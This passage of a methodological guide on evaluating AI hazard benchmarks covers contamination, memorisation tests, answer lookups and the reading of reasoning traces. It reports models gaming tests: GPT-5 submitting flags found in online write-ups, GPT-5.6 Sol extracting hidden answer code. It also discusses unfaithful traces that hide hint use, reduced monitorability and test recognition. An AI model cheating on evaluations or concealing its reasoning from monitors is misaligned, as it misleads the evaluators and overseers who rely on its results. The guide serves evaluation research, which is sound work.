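The easiest check compares the benchmark's release date with the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. Llama 3.3 passes this check for WMDP, since its reported cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. But a cutoff usually describes the main phase of training. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, nine months after WMDP, and could have used newer material in the final tuning.

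Parts of a benchmark can also be older than the benchmark. For a cybersecurity challenge, the relevant date is that of the original competition, because write-ups appear soon after it ends.

For current models, comparing the training cutoff with the test's release date rarely rules out that the model has seen the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of the model's public web data, more than a year after WMDP's release. A late cutoff shows only that the model could have seen the test. Anthropic had some concern that contamination had inflated the model's score of 99.79 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that students took that February, but the dates alone can't show by how much.

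A web search can show whether an item is public. The BenchMarker toolkit searches Google for the question and its correct answer, then uses GPT-5 to check whether the results contain the item exactly or almost exactly. Pages that contain only the relevant knowledge don't count as matches, which is the right rule for a hazard benchmark.

To test the method, Balepur and colleagues had people look for 229 questions on four search engines. The toolkit's results matched theirs for 71 percent of the questions, while calling every question contaminated would have been right for 54 percent. Of the questions the toolkit flagged, 86 percent were contaminated. The published figures imply that it found about 56 percent of the questions that people found, and that more than a third of the questions it cleared were online. It missed questions mainly because Google's service for programs returns only some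 of the results that a person would see. If the same error rates hold for MMLU, where the toolkit flagged 45 percent of questions, the true share is closer to 59 percent.

A benchmark's age was a poor predictor of how much of it was online. The toolkit found almost none of HellaSwag online but 47 percent of TruthfulQA, which is newer. Questions from student exams turned up more often than others, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites.

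Balepur and colleagues conclude that contaminated questions tend to inflate accuracy. Ten models averaged 85 percent on the flagged MMLU questions and 75 percent on the rest. But across all 12 benchmarks the averages were 78 and 76 percent, and accuracy on the flagged questions was higher in four benchmarks and lower in eight. The comparison didn't control for difficulty, and basic questions may be more common on flashcard sites. Removing all the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking, and every model's score was within 0.8 points of its score after the same number of questions were removed at random. Contamination may still have a large effect on a particular benchmark, but this audit doesn't provide a general figure that an evaluator could subtract from a hazard score.

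Searching the web for WMDP questions tells you little, since anyone can download the whole benchmark. It is more useful for checking whether a supposedly private question has leaked, but the search discloses the question to the search engine's operator. A search also can't show whether a developer filtered out a page before training or bought the same material from a private supplier.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, a long random sequence, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can give a model the first part of the string and check whether it completes the rest. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes one has not done so by luck.

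A correct completion shows that the model saw the string, but not necessarily the questions, because the string may also appear in documents about the benchmark. A failure is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because someone may have copied a question into a forum without the string, or the model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it.

### Looking for memory in the model's output

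Evaluators can also test the model's memory by hiding one option of a multiple-choice question and asking for its exact words. The hidden option should be a wrong one. Suppose the question asks which cheese goes into a traditional tiramisu. A model that knows Italian cooking can answer mascarpone, but it can't work out from that knowledge that the question writer chose ricotta, feta and halloumi as the wrong options. If halloumi is hidden and the model fills it in, the model has either made a lucky guess or seen the question.

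*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which models correctly guessed masked options in benchmarks such as MMLU over half the time. That result is now mostly of historical interest because it predates WMDP and all current models. It also needs a baseline, because some options are easy to guess without having seen the test, such as the one missing from "north, south, east". An evaluator should also mask options in new, unpublished questions by the same writers and compare the two success rates. Masking won't detect a model that has memorized the right answer but not the distractors.

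In likelihood-based tests, the evaluator uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text to check whether the model has memorised it. The evaluator calculates the same length-adjusted score as in the cloze format, but for the whole item. Memorised text tends to get an unusually high score, but so does predictable text, such as a stock phrase, so the score means little without something to compare it with.

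One good comparison is with the same questions in a different order. A model that has never seen the benchmark's file has no reason to find the published order of the questions more probable than any other. The evaluator shuffles the questions m times and counts the number r of shuffled versions that are at least as probable as the original. The probability of a result this extreme by chance is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + m).

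If the model assigns each of 99 shuffled versions a lower probability than the published one, p is 0.01. The same test works on the order of the options within a question. Four options have 24 possible orders, so for a model that hasn't seen the test, the published order should be the most probable in about 53 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. This assumes that the question writers ordered the options at random. If they put numbers in ascending order, or put "both A and C" last, a model could prefer the published order without having seen the test.

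These tests can detect a copy of the file, but they will probably miss a paraphrase and, like cloze scoring, they need token probabilities.

For longer answers, an evaluator can compare what the model writes with the known solution. Anthropic did this for SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for models to fix. According to *SWE-bench*, a page in a third-party online guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised each fix. It looked for code reproduced word for word and for distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. *Section 6* of the same guide reports that pass rates stayed stable whichever threshold Anthropic used to exclude fixes suspected of being memorised, and that Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models.

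A similar audit could compare a model's solution to a cybersecurity challenge with public write-ups of that challenge. It would catch a model that copies odd variable names or a needless step, but not one that remembers the central idea and writes its own code. For a hazard benchmark, though, remembering the central idea may be real knowledge.

### Rewording and reordering

A model that remembers only an item's wording or the letter of its correct answer should do worse once the evaluator changes them. The question about tiramisu might become "A cook is following the classic tiramisu recipe. Which cheese should they buy?" This version tests the same knowledge and has the same answer. A subject expert should check every reworded item, since a small change in a technical question can alter the answer.

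In an invented example with 400 items, the model answers 340 of the originals correctly (85 percent) and 316 of the reworded versions (79 percent).

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 304 | 36 | 340 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

Only the items on which the two results differ tell us anything about the effect of rewording. Call the number that the model got right only in the original b (36) and the number it got right only when reworded c (12). With n items, the paired difference d and its standard error are

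d = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The difference is 24/400, or 6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from 0.7 to 11.3 points, because it would ignore that the same questions are hard in both versions.

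This interval excludes zero, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could have a cause other than memory, since the new wording may be less clear or the model may be sensitive to wording in general. To test whether memory is the cause, the evaluator needs items that the model can't have memorised, reworded in the same way by the same people.

Suppose the evaluator writes 400 new items, and rewording them lowers the score by 4 points (b = 28, c = 12). The drop on the benchmark is then only 2 points larger, with a 95 percent interval of −2.5 to 6.5 points for the difference. Most of the apparent memorisation was sensitivity to wording, and the rest could be chance. To measure the difference to within 2 points, the evaluator would need about 2,060 items in each set, more than WMDP has in biology, so rewording tests can detect heavy memorisation but not a slight amount.

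A model's score on WMDP can fall when only the format of the questions changes. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) tested models on WMDP's biology questions in pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy on each question fell by 8.5 percent of its original value, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 31.6 percent. A second version combined the answers to both questions into 16 options, and the falls were 16.6 and 35.5 percent. GPT-4o's loss nearly doubled in the second version, although its knowledge of biology was the same.

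They also fine-tuned both models on paired questions from WMDP's chemistry section. GPT-4o's drop on paired biology questions then shrank from 8.5 to 5.3 percent, and GPT-4o mini's shrank from 31.6 to 23.7 percent. Because the training questions were about chemistry, practice with the format probably explains much of the improvement.

In another experiment, Ivanov and Volkov left the questions unchanged and added city names as extra wrong options. Anyone who knows biology could rule these out, such as Kyoto in a question about a part of the body. Even so, going from four to ten options lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percent of its original value, and going to 26 lowered it by 11 to 17 percent. A model that has never seen WMDP could lose as much, so these drops alone don't show that a model has memorised the option sets.

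A stable score doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised anything. Anthropic wrote altered versions of questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. Mythos Preview scored 83.2 percent on the originals and 85.1 percent on the altered versions, and the other models also did slightly better on the altered ones. *Section 6* presents this as a sign that memory had little effect. But if the altered questions were 5 points easier, memory could have added 3 points to the original score and produced almost the same result. Testing a model whose training data ends before the benchmark's release would show whether the two versions are equally hard.

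Anthropic left the results for another visual benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because it found many of the images in its training data and could not easily build equally difficult variants. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but for a hazard benchmark it would be better to publish the score with a warning, because leaving out a high score could hide a danger.

Reordering the options takes less work than rewording the question and can't change its meaning, as long as no option refers to another by letter. But it only detects whether a model has memorized the letter of the correct answer or the order of the options. A model that has memorized the words of the correct answer will still choose it in any position. As in the choices-only test, the evaluator should average the results over several orders.

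### Replacing the right option

An evaluator can test whether a model depends on the words of the correct answer by replacing that answer with "none of the others". In the question about tiramisu, the options would become ricotta, feta, halloumi and "none of the others". A model that knows the recipe can reject all three cheeses, but one that has only learned to pick "mascarpone" for this question won't find that word among the options.

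The new option must go in a different position from the right answer it replaces. If mascarpone was option A and "none of the others" becomes option A, a model that memorised the letter will still be right. The evaluator also has to replace a wrong option in some of the other items, or "none of the others" will always be correct. WiCkeD does this automatically because it chooses which option to replace at random, but an evaluator testing for memorisation should report results separately for the items that lost their right answer.

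A drop on those items is hard to interpret because the model now has to know that three answers are wrong, which takes more knowledge than recognising one that is right. As with WiCkeD, the model may also be reluctant to choose the new option, and some questions ask for the best answer. The evaluator should make the same replacement in new questions, as with rewording, and check how much more the score drops on the original ones. If the model still does well, the evidence is clearer, because memory of the original answer's words or letter can't explain its success.

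### Private and newly written questions

New questions avoid most of these problems, because a model can't remember a question that didn't exist when its developer trained it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, cites LiveBench as a general benchmark that limits contamination by drawing on recent sources. On a hazard benchmark, recent sources would change what the test measures, since knowing last month's virology papers isn't the same as knowing established virology. It is better to write new questions about established facts.

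The new questions also have to be as hard as the published ones. An evaluator can check this with an older model that could not have seen either set. If the older model does equally well on both and a newer model does better on the published set, the most likely explanation is that the newer model memorized published questions.

WMDP provides half of this comparison, reporting that two models scored similarly on the public biology questions and the 122 private ones. The test preceded the benchmark's release, so neither model could have memorised the published questions. The similar scores therefore suggest that the two sets are similarly hard, but they are no evidence about memorisation in later models. Testing a current model on the private questions would provide the other half. With only 122 private questions, a gap of less than about six points between its public and private scores could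 be due to chance if its accuracy is near 90 percent.

Running private test questions through a developer's service gives the developer the text. Anthropic, for example, trains on conversations from users who have agreed to share them, so a tester with the wrong account setting could add a private test to the next model's training data. An evaluator should get a written agreement that the developer will not keep or train on the prompts, and should hold back some questions for later.

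### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up the answers while taking the test, even if the benchmark came out after the model did. Private tests can also leak from the systems they run on.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. Some of the logs came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. GPT-5 had solved challenges with solutions it found online three times, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so once. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded write-ups, searched them for the characters at the start of that competition's flags and submitted the match. CAISI also discovered that it had left a flag in a configuration file, where agents (models that can use tools over many steps) had found it. Agents also often tried to guess flags from the wording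 of a challenge, but never succeeded.

Hamin and Edelman report in CAISI's overview that at least 0.3 percent of Cybench logs contain a successful lookup. That share is too small to change the average score much, but the figure dates from 2025 or earlier, and the only two models with successful lookups were among the more capable ones. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute lists searching the internet for solutions among the common forms of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests.

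Question sets have the same weakness. In *Search time Contamination*, Scale AI, a company that tests models, named the problem of an agent's search results containing clues to an answer because they derive from the test itself. For example, the agent may find a copy of the questions and answers on the dataset site Hugging Face.

A real attacker's model would have the web too, so finding general information online is part of the danger. A model that finds a paper on yeast while answering a question about bread has done what it would do for a user, and so has one that finds public instructions for exploiting a known flaw in common software. Finding an answer key or write-up for the test's target is different, because an attacker with a new target would have neither. CAISI draws a similar line by asking whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates.

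Blocking the sites that host a benchmark helps, but copies appear elsewhere, and blocking all web access may remove tools that the task needs. Evaluators also have to read the logs. AISI reviews them by hand for all its published capability results. CAISI recommends using a model to help with the review, because spot checks can miss rare events. If the model looks up an answer in 0.3 percent of logs, a reader who checks 100 at random will find no cases about 74 percent of the time.

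After finding a lookup, the evaluator can either mark the answer wrong or remove the leak and run the question again. Anthropic has done both on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. For Opus 4.6 working alone, a better detector found three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For a multi-agent version, the detector found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly a full point.

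Rerunning is the better choice for a hazard benchmark. A model that looked up an answer may also have been able to work it out, and marking that answer wrong would then understate what the model can do.

Rare lookups matter more when evaluators allow many attempts. Anthropic counted a Cybench challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and reports that Opus 4.6 solved about 100 percent of its challenges by that measure. If a model found a leaked solution in 0.3 percent of its attempts, independently each time, then with 30 attempts per challenge it would find one for about 9 percent of the challenges. Evaluators should therefore count a challenge as solved only after checking that at least one successful attempt did not involve a lookup.

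## Reading the model's reasoning

The log of a cybersecurity test can show that an agent looked up the answer. When a model answers without tools, its reasoning trace is the closest thing to a log. Subject experts can read a sample of traces and estimate how many correct answers the model reached by the intended route. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the traces' faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what determined the answer. Experiments show that faithfulness varies widely between models and kinds of question.

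### Thinking aloud, in people and in models

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem, and researchers reconstruct their steps from the transcript. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon wrote the standard account of the method. An old worry is that talking changes how people think. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. They asked 640 people to think aloud and had another 60 play without that instruction.

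On the same problems, the people who talked took 125.1 seconds on average and the others took 117.7. The people who talked also solved slightly fewer problems (49 percent against 53), though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups found the same problems hard, and their average times on each problem had a correlation of 0.95. Talking slowed people down, but there was no sign that it changed how they solved the problems, which agrees with an earlier analysis of 94 studies.

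A person thinking aloud could do the same thinking silently, but a model's trace is part of the work, because the model reads what it has written each time it produces the next token. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that evaluators treat the trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) On this view, a trace is most informative when a problem has too many steps for the model to solve without writing them down. If the model can answer at once, the trace may have little to do with how it chose its answer.

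People in a think-aloud study are trying to report their thoughts, while developers train reasoning models mainly to get right answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training usually keeps traces relevant and not blatantly false. The training gives a model no particular reason to be brief, or to say early on that it has settled on an answer.

### Coding a sample of traces

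1. Draw separate random samples of correct and incorrect answers. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a single sample of 150 would contain only about 15 wrong answers.
2. Remove the model's name and the answer key. Give the coders the note on the intended response process that the evaluator wrote before the test.
3. Have two experts in the subject code every trace independently.
4. Measure their agreement, then have them discuss each disagreement and settle on one code.
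5. Report the share of correct answers that the model reached by the intended route, with a margin of error, beside the shares for the other codes.

Five codes are enough for most purposes. The traces below are invented examples of a model answering the earlier question about a baker who doubles the salt in a dough. The correct answer is B.

| Code | What the coder looks for | Invented trace |
|---|---|---|
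| Intended route | The facts and steps in the note | "Only the salt differs. It draws water out of the yeast, so there is less gas. B." |
| Partial knowledge | Relevant knowledge, with a guess filling a gap | "Extra salt can't help yeast, so not A. D is silly. Probably B." |
| Cue | A choice based on the form of the options | "B is the only one that gives a reason. B." |
| Recalled item | Memory of this particular question | "This is the salt question from the baking quiz. It was B." |
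| Unsupported | An empty trace, or reasons that don't lead to the answer | "Dough likes a warm kitchen. B." |

The incorrect answers help check the codes. If experts find the intended route as often among wrong answers as among right ones, following that route doesn't explain why the model gets answers right. A trace that follows the route perfectly but ends in an answer marked wrong may also mean that the answer key is wrong.

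Suppose two experts code 100 traces from correct answers and agree on 79 of them.

| Code | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended route | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Partial knowledge | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| Cue | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Recalled item | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Two people who used each code this often, but at random, would agree on

0.60 × 0.54 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.378

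of the traces. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378), or 0.66. The evaluator would report that 57 percent of correct answers followed the intended route, with a 95 percent interval from about 47 to 67 percent. If the model answered 90 percent of the whole benchmark correctly, it got about 51 percent of the questions right by the intended route, as far as the traces show.

Coding traces by hand is slow. Two researchers in the think-aloud study took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts, or about ten minutes per transcript. At that pace, 150 traces would take each expert about 25 hours. A Claude model coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74. However, all seven language models that Wurgaft and colleagues tried agreed less with the human coders than the humans agreed with each other. An evaluator could have experts code a sample, report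 how well a model agrees with them on it, and let the model code the rest.

### Planting a hint to see whether the trace mentions it

An evaluator can measure faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that is known to change the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it in its trace. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as a suggested answer. The cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, did so 39 percent of the time.

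Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered a question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and a Claude model judged whether the trace depended on the hint. The switching rates below are calculated from Young's counts.

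| What the hint told the model | Runs in which the answer switched | Switches acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 34% | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this option as the answer | 26% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 47% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79.4% |

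The rate also varied by model, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of its switches, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The definition of acknowledgment alone can change the result by many percentage points. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 switches. A keyword search found that 74.4 percent of traces acknowledged the hint. Keywords plus a panel of three models gave 82.6 percent, and a stricter Claude judge gave 69.7 percent. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3 percent and the Claude judge gave 53.9 percent, presumably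 because many traces mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Human coders face the same choice, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether a trace that mentions a cue counts as relying on it.

Chance can also make traces look unfaithful. Young ran each version of a question only once, so a model might have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. A sixth type of hint, which only moved the wrong option to position A, produced 186 switches. If chance caused as many of the 650 switches under the "earlier conversation" hint, and none of those traces mentioned the hint, the models would have acknowledged it in about 50 percent of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5 percent. Running each version several times would reduce this problem.

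The final explanation that a model gives its user is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An evaluator who can't get the raw traces should not code the explanations instead.

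Models may acknowledge shortcuts on a hazard benchmark less often than these rates suggest. The hints in Young's table state an answer in words, whereas a cue such as option length does not. Young excluded the sixth type of hint, which also added no words, from the comparison. Another difference is that planted hints usually point to wrong answers, while a useful cue points to the right one. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

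Models can also use simple hints more easily without mentioning them. The forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated an earlier experiment on newer models. When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When using the hint required complex reasoning, undisclosed use fell close to the no-hint rate. Choosing the longest option is a very simple shortcut, so models may use it without mentioning it.

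The best test for a hazard benchmark is therefore to plant the benchmark's own cues in new questions. An evaluator could lengthen a wrong option in half of them, find the items where this changes the model's choice, and count how often length appears as a reason in the traces for those items. That rate can be used to roughly correct the share of answers that experts coded as cue-driven. If experts code 8 percent of correct answers as cue-driven, and such cues appear in the traces 70 percent of the time when they affect the answer, the true share is about 11 percent. If they appear only 40 percent of the time, the true share is 20 percent, and experts probably coded the other 12 points as intended route or partial knowledge.

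Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for models that gave the same answer to logically opposed questions and justified it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether rye dough rises faster than wheat dough and when asked whether it rises more slowly. In the study, models trained to reason did this less, but still did it.

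### Shortening or altering the trace

If a trace produced the answer, cutting it short or changing it should affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models could still reach the correct answer after the researchers stopped the reasoning early or put errors into it. How much the trace mattered varied considerably between tasks.

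Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, to predict the answer. They also had another model, the monitor, read the trace so far and report whether the trace had reached a conclusion.

On a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the beginning of the trace. The monitor caught up later, so the text lagged behind a choice the model had effectively made. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions need several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast between the two benchmarks was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative"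 when it continues after the model has settled on its answer. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe's confidence in the answer was over 90 percent before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times. On a question about Python, R1 first followed the rules of version 2. It then noted that the question specified version 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

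Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking, were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout. Coders can therefore treat a change of mind as some evidence that the model was still working out its answer, but it is weaker evidence about that particular step, because the text and the probe did not reliably shift at the same time.

To run the shortening test on a hazard benchmark, an evaluator can cut each trace at several points, including before the first word, and force an answer each time. For a factual biology question, recall may be the intended way to answer, but recall and cues both produce answers that are settled from the start, so this test cannot tell them apart. It is more useful for questions that are supposed to need inference. If the model has its answer before writing anything, the written inference did not produce it, although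 the model may have worked through the steps internally.

Altering a step tests more directly whether the model's answer depends on it. In the salt question, the evaluator could change "salt draws water out of the yeast" to "salt feeds the yeast" and let the model continue. A model that depends on what it has written should then choose A. If it still chooses B, it may have ignored the altered step or spotted the mistake, so the evaluator has to check whether the continuation corrects the error.

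### How models pick an option internally

Researchers can also look inside a model to study how it chooses an option, rather than relying on what it writes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe et al., 2024) traced the choice of answer letter to one to three middle layers of the models it examined. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another.

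*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) suggests that two small open models picked an option by its content and then found the letter that went with it. Probes trained on the models could tell which position in the list a model would choose as soon as it had read the last option, but could tell the letter only shortly before the answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters and left the options in place, a probe for the winning position still worked at the end of the list, while a probe for the winning letter failed there. The models were small and the questions covered grade-school science and colour, so the result may not extend to large models or hard questions.

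*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examined the step at which a model selects an option's content. It identified a few attention heads that attend mainly to the text of the options, and a single internal feature that steers them towards one option. Persuasive text earlier in the prompt changed this feature, which shows that things other than knowledge can influence which option a model selects.

None of these studies can show whether a correct choice came from knowledge or from a cue. Wong and colleagues, for example, trained a probe direction on science questions, and it picked out the winning option perfectly on colour questions too. Each colour question states its answer, as in "This object is white. What color is this object?", so a model can solve it by matching a word. The signal therefore appears to mark the winning option however the model chose it. To find out why an option won, researchers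 would have to trace the signal back to its source. The bird-question study described earlier began to do this by locating a preference for longer options in a model's middle layers.

Because the process has two stages, a model may score low by choosing the right option internally and then attaching the wrong letter to it. Evaluators can check for this without access to the model's internal states by asking for the words of the option as well as its letter.

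### Less readable reasoning in 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Monitorability is how well someone reading a trace can work out particular facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the trace need not describe everything that led to the answer.

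*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, introduced the measure that the company uses:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the answers a hint influenced and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it never clears any.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Empty or nearly empty traces were also more common. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two of the tests. In those tests, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained a rationale that looked independent of that information. An expert coding such a trace would probably record that the model took the intended route.

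Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, including tasks that need an immediate numeric answer. OpenAI cites the UK's AISI as suggesting that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times as long. As a result, more answers will be coded as "unsupported". An empty trace is not evidence of a shortcut, so an evaluator who counts only intended-route answers as knowledge would underestimate a model like Astra. In the example above, 13 of the 100 correct answers had unsupported traces, so the intended share could be as high as 70 percent if the model reached all 13 by the intended route.

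OpenAI does not know why the model became better at controlling its trace, but says it is quite confident that architecture changes weren't the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several outside safety researchers told the magazine they worry that other developers may copy the technique and take it further, until humans can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

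METR argued in 2025 that people had drawn too strong a conclusion from the faithfulness experiments, because a trace can leave things out and still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. That remains a fair reason to read traces, and OpenAI also found that monitors do better with traces than with actions alone. But the argument is strongest for long tasks, where a model has to write down its plans. Most hazard benchmark questions are short, and Astra was least monitorable when its traces were short. A trace that openly mentions a cue is therefore better evidence than one that looks like sound reasoning.

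### One evaluation, three results

Evidence about how a model reached its answers can change a headline result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

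| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of these numbers is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

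Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, just as marking a looked-up answer wrong can. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

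A hazard benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and experts find that 20 of those answers came from a cue. The model scores 80 percent if the evaluator accepts all correct answers, 60 percent if the evaluator counts the 20 as wrong, and 75 percent if the evaluator removes those questions. Publishing all three scores shows readers how much the result depends on the scoring rule. Where time allows, it is better to remove the cue from the 20 questions and ask them again.

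METR could make these distinctions partly because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw traces. METR acknowledges that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Explaining a low score

A model may get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or because it knows and doesn't give it. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but a model may also give a vague or deliberately safe answer. Its trace may then show that it considered the question too dangerous to answer fully. Testing a version of the model with fewer restrictions helps to tell whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

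Signs that the model recognizes the test are harder to interpret. Any four-option question about virology looks like part of a test, so a capable model will very likely notice. This affects the score only if the model answers differently as a result. OpenAI's Astra card distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning in the trace about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI says evaluators can treat tests with metagaming much like contaminated ones.

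Signs that models recognise tests have become common in their reasoning. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, 9.6 percent of Astra's runs contained reasoning about being in a test, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, found such reasoning in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. These tests measured behaviour, not knowledge, so the percentages may differ on a hazard benchmark.

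An evaluator can check whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects the result by comparing runs with and without that recognition. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's runs received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference was about 57 percent after OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model's trace showed recognition, so stated recognition doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour. On a hazard benchmark, the fairest comparison is between repeated runs of the same question, because some questions look more like tests than others. The comparison can't detect recognition that a model doesn't write down.

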